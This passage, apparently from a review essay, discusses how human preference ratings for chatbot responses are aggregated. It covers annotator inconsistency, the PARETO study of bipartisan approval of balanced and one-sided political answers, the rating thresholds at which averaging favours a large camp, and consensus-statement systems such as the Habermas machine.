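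Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training it to distinguish ties, slight preferences and strong preferences, and by allowing for annotators' tendency to judge similar responses alike. This version scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 without losing accuracy. Another version learned the distribution of HelpSteer2's five-point ratings and scored 0.65, with an accuracy of 66%. These results fit the theory that comparisons alone reveal little about disagreement and more detailed answers reveal more. But even the best model would rank a disputed pair below an undisputed one about a third of the time, so it is a poor substitute for asking several people.

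### Whether ratings are stable preferences

All these methods assume that raters have preferences to discover. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotations don't reflect stable opinions. It draws on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people often gave very different answers to the same political question when asked again later.

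A rater's answer may express a genuine preference, or it may be one of three other kinds of answer. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot, so it depends on the wording or on what comes to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as a misread question.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person rated very similar material twice on a 100-point scale, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were. Some of the paired PluriHarms prompts differed in meaning, so different ratings could be reasonable. Among the prompts the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of the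 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where a person had rated the same exchange more than once. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference that was still forming. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Non-attitudes make up 57% of these cases, but the researchers selected them for their inconsistent ratings, so the figure doesn't mean that 57% of all annotations are meaningless.

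Inconsistent annotators can also change the overall result. In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgment of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract describes the full 13.2 points as the shift caused by filtering.

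The link between consistency and high ratings may also be partly a result of the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Consistent annotators' higher ratings are therefore not necessarily more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering would produce better reward models.

#### What this means for claims of polarisation

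Unstable answers can make camps look larger than they are. Suppose raters prefer A to B by 55% to 45%, but 30% of them have no opinion and choose at random. These raters add 15 percentage points to each side, so only 40% of raters have a stable preference for A and 30% have one for B. If the developer asked the same raters again, 15% would change their answer. The first formula from Saravanan and colleagues would then give a persistent disagreement of 0.69, instead of the 0.99 expected from two fixed camps.

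The camps in this example are still large. The findings are a reason to doubt claims of polarisation that rest on a single answer from each person, but they don't show that polarisation is absent. A change of 15 points doesn't necessarily move someone to the other side. One PRISM annotator rated a neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, both in the upper half of the scale. Most pairs of ratings in both datasets differed by less than 15 points.

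Annotators who consistently disagree may be interpreting the instructions differently rather than expressing opposing values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could answer repeated questions consistently, which would make them appear to hold opposing values. Clearer instructions might remove this kind of disagreement.

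## What raters choose on contested questions

Real people's ratings are less extreme than the invented ones in the police example, where each camp's favourite gets a 5 from its supporters and a 1 from its opponents, and the compromise gets a 4 from everyone. Stray and colleagues collected real ratings of the same three kinds of response, on police funding and nineteen other issues, and published them as the PARETO dataset. On a five-point scale, people gave an average of about 4.0 to a response that took their side, 3.7 to a balanced one and 2.9 to one that took the other side.

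### Approval from both sides of twenty issues

Stray and colleagues chose issues that divide Americans and depend more on values than on facts. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. Five chatbots answered each question with their default settings, and GPT 5.4 also wrote a response for each side and a balanced one. For the balanced response, the researchers gave GPT the two one-sided responses and told it to shorten them to the same length, varying which side came first. This produced 1,600 responses of up to about 150 words each.

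The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each took a position on four of the issues and read one response about each. They rated how far they agreed with seven statements about each response, such as "I approve of this AI response". This produced 208,152 ratings, of which 29,736 were ratings of approval. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree". The table shows the average approval over all twenty issues.

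| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

A side here is the group of people who took the same position on an issue. Most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers across their four issues, so the people on each side change from one prompt to another.

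On every issue, at least one of the eight kinds of response scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best responses reached 0.70 with both sides on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, but scored lower on abortion and healthcare. These figures are averages over the ten questions on an issue, so they don't show that every question had a response both sides liked. Only about 19 people rated each individual response.

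An average of 0.68 also doesn't show what share of people found a response acceptable, because it could come from mild approval from most people or from a mixture of enthusiasm and disgust. The shares of very low and very high ratings suggest mild approval. Participants gave balanced responses very low ratings (an average of 0.25 or less over the seven statements) in 4% of cases, compared with 14% for one-sided responses and 7% for defaults. They gave balanced responses very high ratings (0.75 or more) in 42% of cases, compared with 34% for one-sided responses and 37% for defaults.

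These figures are some evidence against the objection that broadly acceptable responses are merely inoffensive. The balanced responses got more very high ratings than the one-sided ones, which had little chance of pleasing half their readers. But 20% of the people who disliked a balanced response called it unclear or incoherent, compared with 6% of those who disliked a one-sided response, and 10% complained of false balance. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

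### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues use these scores to define political neutrality. They call a response neutral if it achieves maximum equal approval, which means it gets as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their levels of approval as close as possible.

The definition has two parts. A response is on the Pareto frontier if no other response gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. From the responses on the frontier, the rule then picks the one with the smallest gap between the sides. If $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ are the two sides' approval of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{P}(x)$ is the frontier, the chosen response is

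$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \big|s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y)\big|$$

The averages in the table show why the rule must choose only from responses on the frontier. Grok's default response and the balanced response both have a gap of only 0.01, but both sides approve of the balanced one more. Grok's response is therefore not on the frontier, and the rule can't choose it. Without this condition, a response that everyone disliked equally would count as perfectly neutral.

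The balanced response was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and won on 12. GPT's and Gemini's defaults won on three each and Claude's on two. When the researchers used the maximin rule instead, the balanced response again won on 12 issues, GPT's and Claude's defaults on three each, and Gemini's on two. In theory the two rules agree exactly whenever some response on the frontier has equal approval from both sides.

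The winner on a single issue is less certain than the overall pattern. If the sides were equal in size, about 93 people on each side rated each kind of response to an issue, so chance could easily reverse a difference of a few hundredths.

The rule gives both sides equal weight, regardless of their size. Stray and colleagues defend this partly as protection for minorities, but they accept that an AI can't represent every fringe position. For issues with more than two sides, they suggest representing $k$ positions, chosen so that any like-minded group with at least $1/k$ of the population has one close to its own. A group's size then determines whether it is guaranteed a nearby position, much as it determines which responses the group can block under the proportional veto core.

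People may approve of a false statement that suits them, so approval does not measure accuracy. Stray and colleagues expect that requiring approval from both sides will limit this problem, because each side will object to the other's misleading arguments, but they leave testing this to future work. The requirement would not help with a falsehood that both sides believe.

### How large a camp must be before an average takes its side

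A developer who chose the response with the highest average rating would also choose the balanced one if the camps were about equal in size. With equal camps, that response averages 0.685 and each one-sided response averages 0.61.

The result changes when one camp is much larger. A person on the conservative side rates the conservative response 0.06 higher than the balanced one (0.74 against 0.68), and a person on the liberal side rates it 0.21 lower (0.48 against 0.69). If $p$ is the share of raters on the conservative side, the conservative response has the higher average when

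$$0.06\,p > 0.21\,(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{0.21}{0.27} \approx 78\%$$

The liberal response has the same threshold, because the liberal side gains 0.06 from it and the conservative side loses 0.21. The published scores are rounded to two decimal places, so the true threshold could be from about 74% to 81%. The police example gave a similar threshold of 75% because its invented ratings exaggerated both how much people dislike the other side's response and how much they prefer their own side's response to a compromise, and the two exaggerations nearly cancel out.

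Few representative samples would have 78% on one side of these issues, which the researchers chose for being divisive, but a pool of paid raters might. Stray and colleagues recruited too many liberals in their pilot studies. In the main study, they filled the liberal and moderate places within days but had to raise the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to recruit enough conservatives. A developer who took the first raters to sign up would probably get a liberal majority, though the study doesn't show that it would reach 78%.

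A response can win in such a pool without being openly one-sided. Liberal raters score GPT's default 0.03 higher than the balanced response and conservative raters score it 0.08 lower, so it has the higher average once liberals make up about 73% of raters. Rounding affects this threshold more because the differences are smaller.

The threshold is also an average over issues. Conservatives rated the balanced response on abortion 0.26 lower than the conservative one, and liberals rated the balanced response on police funding 0.14 lower than the liberal one. If the other side rated the one-sided response the usual 0.21 below the balanced one, the one-sided response would win with a conservative camp of 45% on abortion or a liberal camp of 60% on police funding. The other side's drop on abortion is probably larger than usual, which would raise the first figure. Even so, averaging ratings seems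 to protect compromises much less on issues where people object to hearing the other side at all, which is how Stray and colleagues explain the lower ratings for balanced responses.

#### What comparisons would choose

The 78% threshold applies to ratings. Under comparisons, as in the two-camp example, any camp with more than half the raters can be enough.

That example assumes that everyone in a camp prefers their own side's response over the balanced one. If the larger camp makes up 55% of raters, this assumption has to be nearly true for its one-sided response to win. Even if nobody in the other camp picks that response, more than 91% of the larger camp must pick it over the balanced one. If the larger camp makes up 70% of raters, more than 71% of it must.

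PARETO can't show how many people would prefer their own side's response to the balanced one, because each participant read only one response per issue. The average difference of 0.06 is about a quarter of one step on the five-point scale. It could mean that nearly everyone slightly prefers their own side's response, or that many people in each camp prefer the balanced one while others strongly prefer their own side's. The second possibility seems more likely, since participants had to choose one of two positions on each issue and some presumably had only a weak view. If so, comparison training would select the balanced response more often than the two-camp example implies.

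The wording of the question may matter as much as whether participants rate responses or compare them. When participants judged whether a response was fair, instead of whether they approved of it, they scored the balanced response at most 0.02 below the one that took their side. A developer who asked about fairness would therefore reward taking sides very little, even if the raters were partisans.

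### Default responses and charged questions

The liberal and conservative sides differed more in their approval of the chatbots' default responses than of the balanced ones. The liberal side rated GPT's default 0.12 higher, and the gap was about 0.10 for Llama, 0.07 for Gemini and 0.06 for Claude.

Grok's average gap was only about 0.01 because its leans on different issues cancelled out. The liberal side liked its responses more on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and the conservative side liked them more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. The other chatbots' leans also varied by issue. On school vouchers and hate speech, most of the defaults got higher approval from the conservative side.

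The study doesn't establish whether the liberal lean comes from developers' aggregation methods favouring a larger liberal camp. A default response also reflects the text the model learned from, the instructions given to raters and any deliberate adjustment by the developer, and the study doesn't separate these causes. A lean of this size also doesn't make a response divisive in the way the one-sided responses are. GPT's default scored 0.60 with the conservative side, well above the liberal response's 0.47.

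The questions varied in how charged they were, and included "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" and one that simply asked whether the reader agreed with the death penalty. Participants approved of responses to somewhat or very charged questions significantly less than responses to neutral ones, after allowing for the issue, the kind of response and the participant's side. The drop was clearest for the default responses.

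Tests of a chatbot's neutrality that use neutral survey questions will tend to make the chatbot look better than it would in actual use, because they avoid a problem that charged questions create. The chatbot can accept a charged question's premise and annoy one side, or correct it and annoy the other. In PARETO, though, participants judged answers to somebody else's question, and a person who had asked it might react more strongly to having the premise corrected.

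### Prompts with several acceptable responses

PARETO asked about one response at a time. *Hidden Consensus* reports a much smaller study in Malaysia, where participants could accept several responses to the same prompt. The researchers took topics from Malaysian online discussions and had three language models each write a response. Three participants then marked each response as acceptable or not. The final data cover 20 participants and 107 prompts.

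For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses were acceptable to a majority of raters. A method that keeps only the top response would discard the others. The researchers give the example of Malaysia's year of independence, which can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

The 79% figure is almost exactly what one would expect if people accepted about two-thirds of what they read, with no pattern of shared or opposing views. A majority here means two people out of three, and participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each person independently had a 65% chance of accepting each response, a given response would be accepted by a majority 72% of the time, and 80% of prompts would have at least two such responses.

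A stricter test gives a similar result. On 23 prompts (21%), all three raters accepted more than one response, compared with the 18% expected if they had chosen independently.

The study also reports that choosing a single winner for each prompt makes the first response look dominant. It won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14, although the second had slightly more acceptances overall. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, which is common with only three yes-or-no votes, so the order of the winners may depend a good deal on how the researchers broke the ties.

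In 225 of 321 cases (70%), a participant accepted more than one response to a prompt. A comparison between two of those responses would have recorded a winner and a loser, without showing that the participant accepted both. This supports asking raters directly whether each response is acceptable.

The study doesn't show that the discarded responses were broadly acceptable in the sense used here. The researchers recruited people from several ethnic and regional groups, but they assigned raters to prompts at random and didn't divide them into camps. A response that two out of three people accepted might be one that an entire camp rejects, and the study had too few raters per prompt to detect this.

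### Statements written for small groups

In earlier experiments, researchers tried to find statements that people who disagreed could all endorse. In one experiment, the researchers also changed the aggregation rule and asked people to rate the results.

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) worked with groups of four or five people in the UK. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that the researchers had trained further for this task, drafted 16 statements from these opinions. A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, and the system chose the statement with the best predicted result for the group. The participants rated the chosen statement on a seven-point scale.

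The researchers could change what counted as the best result by changing a single number, $\alpha$. If $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are the predicted ratings of the $n$ people in the group, the score of a statement is

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks statements by the product of their ratings, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it approaches the lowest rating, as in the maximin rule. Suppose four people would rate one statement 7 and a fifth would rate it 2, while all five would rate a second statement 5. The first statement wins on the average (6.0 to 5) and on the geometric mean (5.4 to 5), but the second wins at $\alpha = 2$, where the first scores 4.7, and at every higher $\alpha$.

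The system worked well when it used the average. Groups preferred its statements to those of an untrained version of the model more than 70% of the time. They also preferred them, by a smaller margin, to statements the trained model produced without choosing among 16 drafts. Participants preferred their favourite statement from the system to their favourite opinion by another group member 65% of the time. About half the questions had people on both sides, and on 41% of those, everyone agreed at least somewhat with at least one of the system's statements.

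The system's statements were chosen by average rating, but they also did better than the alternatives when the researchers compared only the ratings from the least satisfied person in each group.

#### Changing the rule

In a further experiment, Bakker and colleagues chose statements to maximise either the average, the product or the lowest of the predicted ratings, and had groups rate all three kinds. No rule produced the best result by its own standard, although each should have. The only difference clearly larger than chance was the opposite of what was expected: statements chosen by the average had a higher lowest rating than statements chosen to maximise the lowest rating.

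The researchers suggest that choosing by the average already raised dissenters' agreement, which left little room for the rules to pick different drafts. This is plausible, since all 16 drafts came from a model trained to write consensus statements and probably included few divisive ones. Also, on about half the questions in the main evaluation, nobody in the group took the opposite side from the rest.

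The group sizes may also have contributed. If PARETO's averages applied to these groups, an average would favour a one-sided statement over a balanced one only when more than 78% of the group was on one side. A divided group of four could not pass that threshold, because its larger side has at most 75% of the members, and a divided group of five would pass it only with a four-to-one split.

Prediction errors might also explain why choosing by the average predicted rating did better for the least satisfied person than choosing by the lowest. The lowest of five predicted ratings depends on a single prediction, so a rule based on it can protect the wrong person, while errors partly cancel out in an average.

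Individual participants' ratings also varied. Each person rated every statement twice, and the researchers excluded 31% of participants in the evaluations because their two sets of ratings agreed too little. Unstable preferences are as much a problem for studies of aggregation as for training data.

The result is good evidence that the choice of rule makes little difference when all the candidates are attempts at compromise and the groups are small. It provides little evidence about pools that contain openly one-sided responses, where the rules select different responses in the invented examples.

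#### The Habermas machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed the method into the Habermas machine and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. The process for each question has four steps:

1. About five participants each write an opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how each participant would rank them.
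3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects statements to show the group, whose members rank them. The same rule picks the winner.
4. Participants criticise the winner, the model writes revised statements, and the group votes again.

The main change from the earlier system is that the voting rule uses rankings instead of predicted ratings. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay about the system, defends this choice by arguing that an average depends on how each person uses the rating scale and can reward exaggeration. The researchers also wanted to keep near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all the candidates. The Schulze rule meets both requirements.

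In a test with 75 groups, one person in each group acted as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement that the others preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time.

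Because the Schulze rule follows majorities, three people in a group of five could impose their side's statement on the other two, but that doesn't seem to have happened. According to the essay, the first round of statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave the minority more than its share. This is probably because the language model drafted every candidate as a statement for the whole group and then rewrote the winner in response to criticism.

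That finding concerns whose views appeared in the statements, not who approved of them. Tessler and colleagues also found that support for the majority's position grew during the process. Some of the final agreement may therefore have come from people changing their minds, which a chatbot user who reads a single answer has less opportunity to do.

The essay reports that, in tests that removed parts of the system, the simulated election contributed more than any other part to how strongly people endorsed the statements. These tests show that predicting people's preferences and choosing accordingly helps, but they don't compare the Schulze rule with Borda, an average or maximin.

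### Comparing the rules on divided raters

None of these studies trains or re-ranks a model under several aggregation rules on polarised prompts and then measures approval in each camp. Bakker and colleagues came closest, but they measured average and lowest agreement in small groups, not approval within opposing camps.

PARETO's prompts and responses would suit such an experiment. The same raters would have to both rate and compare several responses to a prompt, including the one-sided ones. The researchers could then fit one reward model to the ratings, another to the comparisons and, for the maximin rule, a separate one to each camp's judgments. Each method would choose from the same new set of responses, and new raters from both camps would judge the chosen responses.

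The experiment would also need to vary the mix of raters. If the camps are split 55% to 45%, an average and maximin should both choose a balanced response on most issues, and it is unclear whether comparisons would too. At 85% to 15%, an average should favor the larger camp's response, while maximin should still choose the balanced one. An experiment with equal camps could easily find no difference between an average and maximin, giving the false impression that the choice between them never matters.

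The study would also need many raters. If ratings within a camp have a standard deviation of 0.3 on PARETO's scale, the researchers would need about 390 people from that camp for each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06, the gap between the camp's own response and the balanced one. Re-ranking would be cheaper, but it would leave out the effect of optimisation strength, which can make a chatbot almost certain to give a response that scores only slightly higher than the alternatives. To measure that effect, the researchers would have to train a separate chatbot under each rule and count how often each one gives a divisive response.
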